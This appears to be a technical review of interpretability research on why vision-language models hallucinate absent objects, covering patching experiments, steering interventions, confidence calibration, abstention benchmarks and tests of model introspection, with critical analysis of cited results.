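A hidden state can contain information that is easy to decode but has no effect on the answer. It can also affect the answer even when a probe can decode little from it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both cases in a small vision model that counts shapes. Their experiment is a simple example of patching.

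### One patching run

The model cuts a picture into patches, as a VLM's encoder does, and reads its answer off one extra position called the summary token. One of the pictures shows a small square and a longer rectangle. Huang and Chang patched the model like this:

1. Run it on the picture with both shapes. It answers 2. Save the hidden states.
2. Run it on the same picture without the rectangle. It answers 1.
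3. Run it on the second picture again, but after a chosen layer, replace the states at the empty patches with the saved states of the rectangle. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.
4. Check whether the answer changes from 1 to 2, then repeat for the other layers.

Copying the states changed the answer only in early layers. The opposite edit, copying the empty patches into the run with both shapes, also worked there and changed the answer from 2 to 1. An empty patch can therefore lower the count even if the model doesn't encode that a rectangle is missing, much as weak evidence for a kettle could produce a "no".

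In the middle layers, copying the states of the square also changed the answer, although both pictures contained the square. Those states must have contained some information about the total, but a probe read the total from them poorly. In the last layers, a probe read the total from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying the states there did not change the answer. Probe accuracy on the summary token reached about 90% by the middle layers, but the token affected the answer only in the last layers. A failed patch at one layer and position is therefore weak evidence about other layers and positions.

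The choice of donor, the run that supplies the copied state, matters just as much. Suppose a VLM wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether a photo contains a kettle. If the donor run uses a photo that does contain a kettle, its states also support "yes", so we can't expect copying them to correct the answer.

### A null result with uninformative donors

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, used donors of this kind. Zhang started with 200 wrong answers per model on adversarial POPE, applied the logit lens at the last prompt position, and counted the correct answer as encoded if it was the top word in at least one of a range of middle layers. This held for 68.5% to 91% of the errors.

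The table splits the errors by type. The last two columns estimate how many false "yes" answers had "no" as the top word in some middle layer, one using Zhang's counts of error categories and the other using the overall rate.

| Model | Correct answer in middle layers | False noes | False yeses | False yeses with "no", from categories | Minimum implied by overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 149 of 200 | 148 | 52 | not given | 1 |
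| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 182 of 200 | 158 | 42 | 18 | 24 |
| InternVL3-8B | 137 of 200 | 84 | 116 | 16 | 53 |

Zhang states that the correct answer appeared in 95 to 100% of false noes and under 5% of false yeses. For Qwen and InternVL3, the false-yes figure contradicts both estimates in the table, which also contradict each other. Some of these two models' false yeses seem to have a "no" in the middle layers, but the number is uncertain.

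In LLaVA's middle layers, "yes" appeared for all 148 questions that the model wrongly answered "no", while "no" appeared for only about 1 of the 52 that it wrongly answered "yes". The middle layers would produce this pattern if they favored "yes" for nearly every question, regardless of the photo. Counting how often "yes" appears there when LLaVA correctly answers "no" would test this. Whatever that test shows, these counts are almost no evidence that LLaVA encodes an object's absence and then ignores it.

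Zhang then copied internal states from runs where the model had answered correctly about a photo into runs where it had answered incorrectly. Patching any one layer and position corrected the answer in none of 50 pairs for LLaVA, none of 44 for Qwen and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer doesn't influence the final one.

A near-zero result for Qwen or InternVL3 under this protocol doesn't show that the model fails to use what it encodes. To prevent a donor from transferring its own correct answer, Zhang required that answer to differ from the receiver's correct answer. If the model wrongly said "yes" when asked about a kettle, the correct answer was "no", so the donor had to be a photo for which "yes" was correct and the model said "yes". That donor supports the wrong answer the receiver already gives. The same problem arises when the model wrongly says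 "no". All the Qwen and InternVL3 benchmarks used yes/no questions, so a result near zero was likely whether or not those models use what they encode. LLaVA's benchmarks also included multiple-choice questions, where a donor can support an answer other than the one the receiver already gives.

The one exception was a single attention head in layer 20 of InternVL3. Copying in its output from donors corrected 26% of the errors in one sample and 32% in a second. The donors supported the wrong answer, so the copied evidence can't easily explain the corrections. Replacing the output with random numbers of the same size corrected 14%, and replacing it with zeros corrected 10%, which suggests that some of the effect comes from disturbing the head.

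Zhang's two attempts to repair errors mainly pushed the models towards "yes". Adding the scores from layer 12 to LLaVA's final scores corrected 128 of 149 false noes and none of 51 false yeses. For Qwen and InternVL3, Zhang added an instruction to say "yes" when in doubt. The instruction corrected 31 of Qwen's 158 false noes and none of its 42 false yeses. For InternVL3, it corrected 19 of 89 false noes and 2 of 111 false yeses.

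### Copying a yellow banana into a blue one

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed models recolored objects, such as a blue banana, and asked for the color. They then copied in hidden states from a donor run on the same object in its normal color, so the copied states could change the answer. The table gives the range across nine models, with 100 pictures each.

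| States copied | Answers changed from the visible color to the usual one |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0–1% |
| All text tokens | 0–2% |
| All image tokens | 51–84% |
| Every token | 60–84% |

Copying every token is almost the same as running the rest of the model on the yellow banana, so the large effect in the last row isn't surprising. The result for the image tokens is more informative because it shows that, at the patched layers, the color that determined the answer was still mostly at the image positions, and later layers read it from there.

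No patch changed an answer from the usual color to the visible one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take this to confirm that the influence runs in one direction, but the donor always showed the usual color, so no patch could have supplied the visible one.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also conclude that patching the last token, the standard method for text models, doesn't work for VLMs. But it probably failed because they patched at too early a layer, before the last token had received the evidence from the image. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) ran eleven models on a picture and replaced some of the hidden states with those from a grayscale copy. In early layers, only replacements at the image positions reproduced the effect of the grayscale picture, and in late layers, replacements at the answer position had the largest effect. The two effects were equal 53 to 74% of the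 way through the models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B this point was at 58%, whereas Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched that model at layer 12 of 32, or 38%.

The patching experiments show that models use the visible color when they answer correctly, but not what happens when a model wrongly calls a blue banana yellow. To study these errors, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared the hidden states for the blue and yellow versions of the image. The states differed about as much when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it correctly answered "blue", with ratios of 0.81 to 1.20 across ten models. The image therefore probably affected the hidden states even when the model answered wrongly. But this measure includes any difference between the two pictures, not just color, and later layers may not be able to extract the color from the hidden states.

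They also report that, across seven models, accuracy correlates at 0.85 with the gap between the two colors' final scores. This is nearly guaranteed, because they count an answer as correct when the visible color has the higher final score.

### Evidence against expectation

Earlier, a simple sum of visual evidence and expectation showed how two equally confident false yeses could differ inside. Vankadaru and DuTell tested a similar idea with pictures that contradict an expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where most people would expect a parrot. They blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this model:

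logit P(follows the image) = a log τ − b π + c

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, τ is how clear the picture is, and π is how strongly the model prefers "parrot" when it gets no picture. The fitted weights a and b were positive for all eleven models, although the estimate of b was uncertain for Gemma-3-12B. In seven of the fits, the strongest blur lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the expectation was weak or strong.

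Clarity and expectation seem to contribute mostly independently, as one would expect if the model adds them up. This result gives no sign that a strong expectation distorts the visual evidence. But the two together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in new items, so most of what decides an individual answer is still unknown.

Vankadaru and DuTell also edited only the unexpected object. Restoring it in a heavily blurred picture raised the share of answers that followed the image by 10 to 35 points in nine models, while restoring an equal area elsewhere changed little. Sharpening the object in a clear picture didn't help any of them. Lost visual detail can cause these errors, but it doesn't seem to be the main problem when the picture is clear. However, sharpening can't add detail that the photo lacks, and the encoder might lose the same detail again.

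Inside the models, removing the influence of the image was easier than increasing it. Vankadaru and DuTell picked the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the image-based answer. Replacing their outputs with average values reversed 4 to 25% of the answers that followed the image in seven of the eight architectures, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads. To correct errors, they tripled each head's deviation from its average. This corrected 12 to 33% of the errors in nine models and did better than random heads in eight. On a second dataset it beat random heads in only five of the nine, and it also spoiled many answers that had followed the image.

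The corrections suggest that in some of these errors the model had visual evidence it could have used. But that evidence was for an eagle that was in the picture, whereas a picture of a kitchen without a kettle has no particular object whose evidence the heads could strengthen.

### Prompts that change what the model uses

A model can also make the opposite error, reporting what it sees when the user asks for general knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed recolored objects to five models and asked about both the visible color ("What color is this strawberry here?") and the usual color ("What color is a strawberry usually?"). When asked for the usual color after seeing a blue strawberry, the models gave it in only 18 to 56% of cases. They reported the visible color much more reliably.

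For the pictures where a model answered both questions correctly, the researchers patched the last token and found that 2.5 to 4.8% of the attention heads had a strong influence. They then silenced the heads that promoted the requested kind of answer. When the prompt asked for the usual color, the model switched to the visible one in 68 to 96% of cases, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers about the visible color changed.

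Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the image by default and need a few heads to answer from knowledge. Their method may exaggerate the difference because they selected the heads by comparing the two prompts. When they selected heads by comparing pictures instead, silencing those heads changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the visible color.

The prompt asked for the usual color, so giving it wasn't an error, and the result doesn't show that these heads cause hallucinations. By contrast, someone who asks whether there is a kettle in the image isn't asking whether kitchens usually have one. A useful test would be to silence the same heads in cases where the model wrongly says that an absent object is present. If the heads supply the expectation of a kettle, some of those wrong answers should change to "no" while correct answers about visible kettles stay the same.

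A request for reasoning can also change which information reaches the answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten models which quarter of a picture an object was in, with the answer options A to D. They took the average hidden state at the object's word for each quarter, C, and pushed the state h towards a different quarter:

h′ = h + α (C(target) − C(original))

When the prompt told the model to answer with only the letter, this push moved answers towards the target in all ten models, by up to 33 percentage points more than a random push of the same size. When the prompt included "Let's think step by step", the effect on the immediate choice of letter was at most 0.6 points in eight of the models. Prompts that asked the model to describe where it saw the object restored an effect in all ten.

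Step-by-step prompts may delay the information's effect rather than block it, because a model that is about to write out its reasoning doesn't normally begin with a letter. In three models, Wang and Xu repeated the push just before the model gave its letter and found that this raised the target's score. Pushing towards a wrong quarter also lowered the accuracy of complete answers with reasoning by 13 to 16 points in several models. However, the push was five times the average difference between the quarters (α = 5), so it may have had effects that the normal signal doesn't.

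Format could matter in the same way for missing things. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Qwen3-VL-8B noticed more missing parts when it answered immediately than when it wrote a justification first. The justification may have kept some of the evidence from reaching the answer, or it may have added new evidence that the part was present, for example by describing a typical object of that kind.

### Components that push towards a false yes

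Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied absent objects directly. They ran five models on adversarial POPE, then added enough noise to the visual tokens to bring accuracy down to chance. Next, they restored one attention or feed-forward component at a time to its state in the ordinary run. Its effect is:

IE = Δ(restored) − Δ(noise), where Δ = score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer

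Liu and colleagues measure each component's effect relative to the total effect of the noise. They assign components with a larger relative effect when the model answered correctly to the "grounding pathway", and those with a larger relative effect when it hallucinated to the "hallucination pathway".

In all five models, the grounding components on average favored the correct answer when the ordinary run was correct and the wrong answer when it was a hallucination. Liu and colleagues conclude that during hallucinations these components follow the model's non-visual expectation, and that the visual evidence isn't missing or weak.

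But most of the reversal would follow from the method. Restoring part of the ordinary run moves the noisy run's answer towards the ordinary run's answer, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Δ is 0 with noise, and restoring one component always recovers a quarter of the difference in Δ between the two runs. If the ordinary run correctly says "no" with a Δ of 4, the effect is +1. If it wrongly says "yes" with a Δ of −2, the effect is −0.5. The component does the same thing both times, and the sign changes only because Δ measures support for the correct answer.

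The reversal doesn't show that expectation replaced visual evidence, because a component would show the same reversal if the encoder had mistaken a toaster for a kettle or if a cluttered photo had contained weak evidence of a kettle. The hallucination components didn't reverse consistently, but the researchers had selected them for the opposite pattern.

When Liu and colleagues restored all the components of a pathway together, the effect averaged only 32% of the sum of their separate effects. The components therefore carry much of the same information, and silencing a few may change little because the others compensate. This could partly explain why silencing absence neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B had a modest effect.

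The strongest causal evidence comes from weakening the hallucination components. Liu and colleagues scaled these components' outputs to a quarter or half of their usual size and compared this with inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts the outputs of attention heads along a direction learned by a probe. The table shows changes in the rate of false "yes" answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Weakened components | Same number of random components | ITI |
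|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.4 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −2.0 | not tested | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | −14.0 | +7.2 | −7.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | −10.0 | +0.7 | −11.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | −6.5 | not tested | −0.5 |

Weakening the selected components removed 40 to 76% of the false yeses, and accuracy fell by at most 2 points. Weakening random components didn't have this effect, so the selected ones contribute to false yeses. They might weaken the visual evidence, add the expectation of an object, or push every answer towards "yes".

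### Better use of evidence or more "no" answers

A small loss of accuracy can conceal a large increase in "no" answers. If half the objects are present, the change in accuracy is:

change in accuracy = ½ (change in hit rate − change in false-yes rate)

For Llama-3.2-11B, the rate of false yeses fell by 14 points. If the model's answers about present objects had not changed, accuracy would have risen by 7 points. For accuracy to stay the same, the model would have had to deny 14 more of every 100 present objects. The reported loss in accuracy of up to 2 points therefore suggests that much of the reduction came from saying "no" more often.

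In the published results for InternVL3-8B, ITI reduced false yeses from 14.5% to 3.5% of absent objects and lowered accuracy by 1 point. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, this means the hit rate, the share of present objects the model correctly reported, fell from about 92% to 79%. Sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from about 2.5 to 2.6, while the criterion, the threshold for answering yes, rose from −0.17 to 0.50. Shifting the threshold alone would have reduced false yeses to about 5%, so the shift accounts for most of their decline.

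One result suggests that weakening the components does more than push every answer towards "no". On AMBER, it reduced false statements about the existence of objects in four of the five models and about relations between objects in three, but clearly reduced those about attributes such as color in only two. A general push towards "no" should have reduced all three types of error, unless the models' answers about attributes were much further from the threshold between "yes" and "no". The components may therefore contribute more to some kinds of "yes", such as agreeing that an expected object is there.

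Vankadaru and DuTell found a similar trade-off with ordinary photographs. Each of their yes/no questions came with two photos that had opposite correct answers. They altered the hidden states of three LLaVA models along the direction of the model's default answer, the one it gave without a photo. Accuracy rose by 2.9 to 13.6 points when the photo contradicted the default answer, but fell by 2.9 to 11.8 points when the photo agreed with it. Overall accuracy fell slightly in all three models. The edit changed how much the models followed their default answers, but didn't improve their use of the photos.

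Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried steering by adding the average difference between the hidden states for recolored and normal objects, either as one direction or through separate features. This raised accuracy on recolored objects by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The average covers many colors, so it can't contain the particular color of one banana. Adding it might help the model use the color in the picture, but it could also just make the usual color less likely. Testing the same edit on yellow bananas would help distinguish these explanations, because making the usual color less likely would produce new errors there.

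Contrastive decoding could in principle separate visual evidence from expectation. As Zhang describes it, the method subtracts the scores that the model gives for a distorted picture from its scores for the real one. A common version can be written for yes/no answers as:

Δ(adjusted) = Δ(photo) + α [Δ(photo) − Δ(distorted)]

Here Δ is the preference for "yes" over "no", and α is the strength of the correction. Suppose the model is asked whether there is a kettle in a photo of a kitchen, and Δ is 3 with the real photo and 5 with the distorted one. The real photo lowers the preference for "yes", and with α = 2 the adjusted preference is −1, so the answer changes to "no". If Δ is 3 both times, the real photo makes no difference to the preference, and the answer stays "yes".

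This reasoning assumes that the model's scores for the distorted picture reflect only what it expects to see. But a noisy picture can make a model favor "yes" for every object, and subtracting those scores then pushes every answer towards "no". Fewer false yeses would be good evidence that the method exposes unused visual information only if the model still recognized about as many present objects, or if d′ rose.

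VISTA, another method that Zhang summarizes, combines a steering vector with a boost to words that earlier layers favor. It reduced hallucinations in open-ended answers by about 40%. A caption can contain fewer invented objects just because it mentions fewer objects overall, so the number of real objects it mentions matters as much as the hit rate does for yes/no questions.

*TruthPrInt* uses a separate detector to read a signal inside the model. When the detector flags the next object as possibly invented, the system goes back to the earlier word in the sentence that the model gave the lowest confidence, replaces it with the model's second choice and continues from there. At a threshold that flags 1% of real objects, the detector flags nearly 20% of invented ones. About one in ten objects in MiniGPT-4's captions is invented, so roughly two thirds of the flags would be correct. This shows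 that the signal can be useful in practice, but not that the VLM itself uses it, since the detector determines when the caption changes.

### How the four explanations fare

The first explanation is that the model never encoded the evidence against a kettle. Causal support for this comes mostly from degraded pictures. When blur removes an object's details, models rely more on expectation, and restoring the object partly reverses this. The support is weaker for clear pictures, although *MissingBench-Verified* found that even object detectors have difficulty with small missing parts. But an encoder could easily fail to register that a kettle's spout is missing and still provide plenty of evidence when there is no kettle.

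The claim that a model encodes the evidence but makes no use of it is probably wrong for many false "yes" answers. When Lan and colleagues replaced an object in a photo, the preference for "yes" usually fell, so the evidence was affecting the output even though the answer often stayed the same.

It is more plausible that models give the evidence too little weight. Amplifying the heads that favor the image corrected up to a third of errors about unexpected objects, and Veikherman and colleagues' experiment with increased attention also supports this explanation. But both experiments strengthened evidence for something visible. For absent things, the most direct support still comes from silencing absence neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B, although that may mostly have changed the model's bias.

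None of these interventions clearly shows distortion, in which the visual evidence itself comes to support a kettle during processing. The reversal in the grounding components would appear even without distortion. The experiments can't rule distortion out either, since a model could add clarity and expectation together on average and still distort the evidence in some photos.

A tendency to answer "yes" has the best causal support as a contributing factor. Several interventions reduced false yeses largely by raising the threshold for answering "yes", which also produced more false noes. The POPE results rule out this tendency as the whole explanation, but it could explain them when combined with graded evidence that an object is present, without a separate representation of absence.

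A better patching experiment would use two photos of the same kitchen, identical except that only one has a kettle, where the model answers "yes" to "Is there a kettle?" for both. Copying the model's internal states at the kettle's location into its run on the photo without a kettle wouldn't change the answer, but it could strengthen the preference for "yes". If it did, the model was already using the kettle's absence when it gave the false "yes", but too weakly to change the answer. If it didn't, even though the same patch worked on kitchens that the model correctly called kettle-free, the evidence was probably lost or blocked before it reached the answer, and repeating the patch at each layer would show where.

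## Whether models can report what they did not see

Suppose a VLM wrongly says that a photo contains a kettle, and the user asks, "Did you really see one?" The photo's visual tokens are still in the conversation, so the model can compare them with the word "kettle" again and answer, "Sorry, there isn't one." That answer would come from checking the image a second time, whereas a report on an internal state would have to depend on what happened inside the model when it first said there was a kettle.

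One way to separate the two would be to block the model's access to the image positions during the follow-up question. The model could then use only the states at the text positions, including those from its first answer. Most published tests leave the image available, so they measure a new judgement about the image.

### Stated confidence

The simplest approach is to ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave Qwen2-VL-2B 100 photos of food with four possible names for each, then degraded the photos with blur, glare, low light and three other faults. The model's stated confidence averaged 0.87 to 0.90 in every condition, including the darkest photos, where it got only 22% right. The average probability the model assigned to the words in its answer usually separated right answers from wrong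 ones much better than its stated confidence did.

The data don't fully support the paper's title. On clean photos, the AUROC was 0.92 for the word probabilities and 0.49 for the stated number, but the model got 99 of 100 photos right, so both figures depend on one wrong answer. On the darkest photos, the model gave 78 wrong answers, and the stated number did slightly better than the probabilities, at 0.68 against 0.62. Under strong glare, the probabilities did better, at 0.91 against 0.69, which fits the title, but that sample is small, with only 13 errors.

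A larger experiment found that both kinds of confidence can stay high when accuracy is no better than chance. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 MSCOCO photos and asked five small VLMs to identify an object inside a red box. In the thickest fog, with visibility of about 2 meters, accuracy fell to chance, but four of the models still gave their chosen option an average probability of 0.68 to 0.84 and stated confidences of 0.61 to 1.00.

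The same models did much better when the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". As the fog thickened, they switched to this option slightly before their accuracy collapsed. When the option was "I don't know" instead, one model switched later, at up to 1.5 times lower visibility. The fog was therefore affecting the models' outputs, although their confidence scores showed little of this effect. But fog is easy to see, so a model could choose the option just because the picture is foggy. Comparing its answers about near and far objects in the same fog would test whether its choice also depends on what it can still make out.

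Stated confidence matches accuracy more closely in some larger models. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, measured the average gap between the two. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the gap was 0.535 for GPT-4.1 and 0.111 for o3, both now old models. OpenAI trained o3 to use images in its reasoning. o3 was also 13 points more accurate, which narrows the gap for any confident model but explains less than a third of the difference.

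A small gap doesn't show that the stated confidence reflects how the model reached a particular answer. A model could learn that geometry problems are hard and state 60% for all of them. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing parts of a model's written reasoning before it stated its confidence. Replacing Qwen3-VL-4B's description of the picture with a different one barely changed its confidence in about 40% of cases. Replacing the final answer barely changed it in 58 to 72% of cases. Hiding all of the reasoning made the model more confident than hiding three quarters of it.

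For a version of the model with extra training in stating confidence, swapping the description made little difference in 82 to 90% of cases. That comparison may exaggerate the harm done by the training, because the trained model gives separate scores for seeing and reasoning, and Yang and colleagues average the changes in the two. If a new description changes only the score for seeing, the average is half of that change. The image also stays available throughout, so a model that ignores its own description could still base its confidence on the image. Its stated confidence would then be another judgement about the image and the question, with little connection to the answer it had just given.

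Several training methods are meant to tie confidence to visual evidence. In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add noise to the region of an object and train the model to state lower confidence as the noise increases. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards lower confidence when the same question comes with a more corrupted picture. These methods should help with poor photos, but a model trained this way could still say confidently that there is a kettle in a sharp photo of a kitchen without one, because the photo has no noise in it.

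### Asking for a better picture

A model that can't see enough could also ask for another photo. This would be especially useful to blind people, who can't easily check whether a photo is blurred or shows the wrong side of a package. Blind and low-vision participants in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), which examined product captions, wanted more guidance on retaking poor photos. Few if any studies measure how often VLMs ask for another photo. *SAVOR* (2026) instead trains a model to crop the photo and zoom in when its stated confidence is low, and then to answer or decline. Zooming in can reveal a small kettle in the corner of a photo, but not one outside the frame.

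### Questions the image cannot answer

Benchmarks of unanswerable questions test whether a model declines to answer when the evidence doesn't support an answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built *MM-AQA* from answerable questions, making about half of them unanswerable, for example by masking part of the picture or changing the question. They asked each question with ordinary instructions and again with a warning about the consequences of wrong answers. The table gives the results for science and engineering questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

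| Model | Declined unanswerable, ordinary | Declined unanswerable, warned | Declined answerable, ordinary | Declined answerable, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | about 0% | about 5% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | about 1% | about 11% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4.0% | 18.2% | about 1% | about 2% |

When warned, the models declined selectively. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about nine times as many unanswerable questions as answerable ones. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the models have uncertainty signals that they normally suppress. But the warning was given in a separate run, and it may have made the model check the picture for problems that it had not registered in the unwarned run.

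How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer also depended on the kind of problem. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, it declined 78.5% of the questions that a reader could tell were flawed from the text, such as those about things that don't exist. It declined only 26.2% when the question was sound but part of the picture was missing, and this second situation is much closer to the case of the missing kettle.

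He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, used unedited photographs and also examined the models' internal representations. They point out that earlier benchmarks usually offer "unanswerable" as an option, which signals that declining is possible. Their benchmark, VAD-R, also tests models without that hint. Half of its 1,852 questions are unanswerable. When asked the questions directly, eight open models declined an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable ones, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When asked whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly answered no for 78.0% of the unanswerable ones, and the closed models for 94.9%. But the open models also wrongly answered no for 22.8% of the answerable questions, and the closed models for 31.6%.

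In both benchmarks, some of the gap between judging and answering comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They used other VLMs to check which questions were unanswerable, and in VAD-R only 926 of 4,066 candidates passed. This check would often have removed questions that VLMs can't recognize as unanswerable, so the benchmarks over-represent questions on which a VLM does well when asked to judge.

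He and Chen's experiment on hidden states avoids the problem of comparing separate runs. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they found the direction that separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model was judging answerability. The same direction separated the two kinds of question during ordinary answering with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 in the judging runs. The information was present even when the model had not been asked about answerability. Probes that received only the question or only the image did no better than guessing, so the direction probably reflects how the two fit together. Few of the probes described earlier had such a strict control.

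To make the model act on this information, He and Chen trained it to output a marker for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before its reply. The share of test questions that it correctly answered or declined rose from 56.7 to 86.3%. The gains were much smaller on two other benchmarks, from 53.3 to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6 to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. If the model had a general signal for missing evidence, the training should have transferred better. It may have learned to recognize only the kinds of missing evidence found in VAD-R.

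Some of these tests are called honesty tests. *MoHoBench* (2025) has over 12,000 unanswerable visual questions in four categories, including false premises and philosophical questions, and reports that most of 28 models failed to stay honest. It scores replies, so it can't distinguish a model that internally represents that a question is unanswerable but doesn't say so from a model that has no such representation.

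### Predicting the effect of a missing input

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked models to describe their own dependence on evidence. In one task, a model received either a film's plot summary or its poster and named the film's genres. It also predicted what it would answer if it had both, and said whether the evidence it had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the missing item. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the median rate of changed answers was 70.1%, but the models predicted a change only 9.6% of the time.

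Those figures exaggerate the failure, because a model can assign a high probability to its answer changing without assigning a high probability to any particular new answer. Suppose it gives its current list of genres a 30% chance of being its final answer and gives every other list a lower chance. The current list is still its best prediction, even though it gives a change a 70% chance.

The question about sufficiency is a fairer test. The models flagged their evidence as insufficient for a median of 11.6% of the inputs, and the answer then changed in 77.6% of those cases. Javadov and colleagues take this to show that the models can recognize missing evidence but usually claim to have enough. But for films, random flags would have been right about 70% of the time. The driving questions, where the model received input from only some of a car's cameras, support the claim better. Answers changed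 only 28.7% of the time, but the median precision of the flags was 100%, and they covered 58.6% of the changes. However, there were only 55 such questions.

### What would show privileged access

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that people usually know whether they are hungry without watching how much they eat. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access, and notes that some accounts of human introspection also give it a smaller role. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a process must meet a stricter standard to count as introspection. It must give more reliable information about an internal state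 than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less.

Song and colleagues use the example of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A language model can sometimes tell from a sentence it has written whether its temperature was high. But Song and colleagues found that models were no better at this for their own text than for text from other models. A model could do it just by noticing that the sentence was odd.

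*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Binder and colleagues that gives a template for testing privileged access. The researchers trained a language model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behavior. In other work, models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed.

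In the kettle example, LLaVA-1.5-7B and a second VLM of similar ability could each predict when LLaVA will falsely answer yes. The second model would receive the same photos, questions and examples of LLaVA's answers. The researchers should then have both models predict the second model's errors, to check whether one is simply a better predictor overall. If each model predicts its own errors better than the other model does, that would be evidence of privileged access.

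LLaVA could predict its own mistakes without introspection, simply by repeating them, because its encoder loses the same details every time it processes a photo. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a similar point about models that explain their own activations better than other models do. A model already works in its own representational space, while another model needs extra training to interpret that space, so the advantage follows from the architecture and doesn't require a special process of introspection.

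A test of privileged access therefore also needs an intervention. If researchers strengthen the absence signal without changing the photo, the model's report about what it saw should change. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the model must not infer the state by reading its own output, and that it must recognize the state internally before putting it into words. Strengthening a signal that directly makes the word "no" more likely would change the report, but the report would not meet the last requirement.

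### Injecting a concept into a vision-language model

Lindsey did this with text by adding a direction for a concept, such as "dog", to a language model's hidden states and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The most capable Claude models detected and named about 20% of the concepts, with almost no false alarms. Work on VLMs is scarce. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) write in *Did I See It or Think It?* that their experiment is, to their knowledge, the first of this type.

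In one experiment, six VLMs saw a gray picture or a photo of an object, and an unrelated concept was injected in some of the trials. Each model had to name what it saw, say whether there was an injected thought, and name that thought. With the gray picture, Gemma-3-27B correctly named the injected concept, without also claiming to see it, in 34.7% of trials. It reported a thought in only 3 of 972 trials without an injection. When the prompt asked for the first word that came to mind, the same injection produced the concept in 3.3% of trials, so the injection wasn't simply making the model say the word. None of the other models clearly passed this test. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of the injections but named only about 3% of the concepts.

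Gemma's reports can therefore depend on an internal state that the researchers changed. But the model did not reliably report where the concept came from. At double the strength, it reported the concept as something it saw in 51% of trials. When a photo of another object replaced the gray picture, the model's success rate fell from 34.7% to 2.7%.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected visual directions for absent objects into Gemma at the image positions in layer 21. Gemma reported seeing the object in 47 to 49% of trials and reported an injected thought in at most 2%. In ordinary captions, it added an absent object to 87% of 108 photos, such as pizzas to a photo of a zebra. If a kitchen scene without a kettle activates "kettle" in a similar way, the model's report of seeing one may be sincere, in the sense that it matches the model's internal state. However, the injections are artificial,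 and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary hallucinations arise this way.

The same experiment shows that a model can fail to report a concept that is available to it, so a missing report is weak evidence of a missing state. When the prompt asked about the injected thought before asking what the model saw, Gemma's success rate fell from 34.7% to zero. Adding a direction associated with reporting a thought raised it to 38.7%.

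All these injections add something. An experiment on absence would instead change a signal such as the activity of the neurons that Kim and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-7B, then ask the model whether it had registered anything missing. It would also need a photo that does contain a kettle, to check whether the change makes the model deny objects in general.

### Training a model to decline

A developer can also train the model to say when the image doesn't support an answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, start from the reason models produce mirages. Standard training raises the probability of the correct answer A, given a question Q and an image V. They compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores the image:

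loss(ignores image) − loss(uses image) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the training data pairs the question "Is the kettle on the stove?" with many photos, and the answer is "yes" for 95% of them. Ignoring the photos then adds only 0.20 nats to the model's average loss per question. If half the answers were "no", it would add 0.69. So when the answer is predictable from the question, training does little to make the model use the image.

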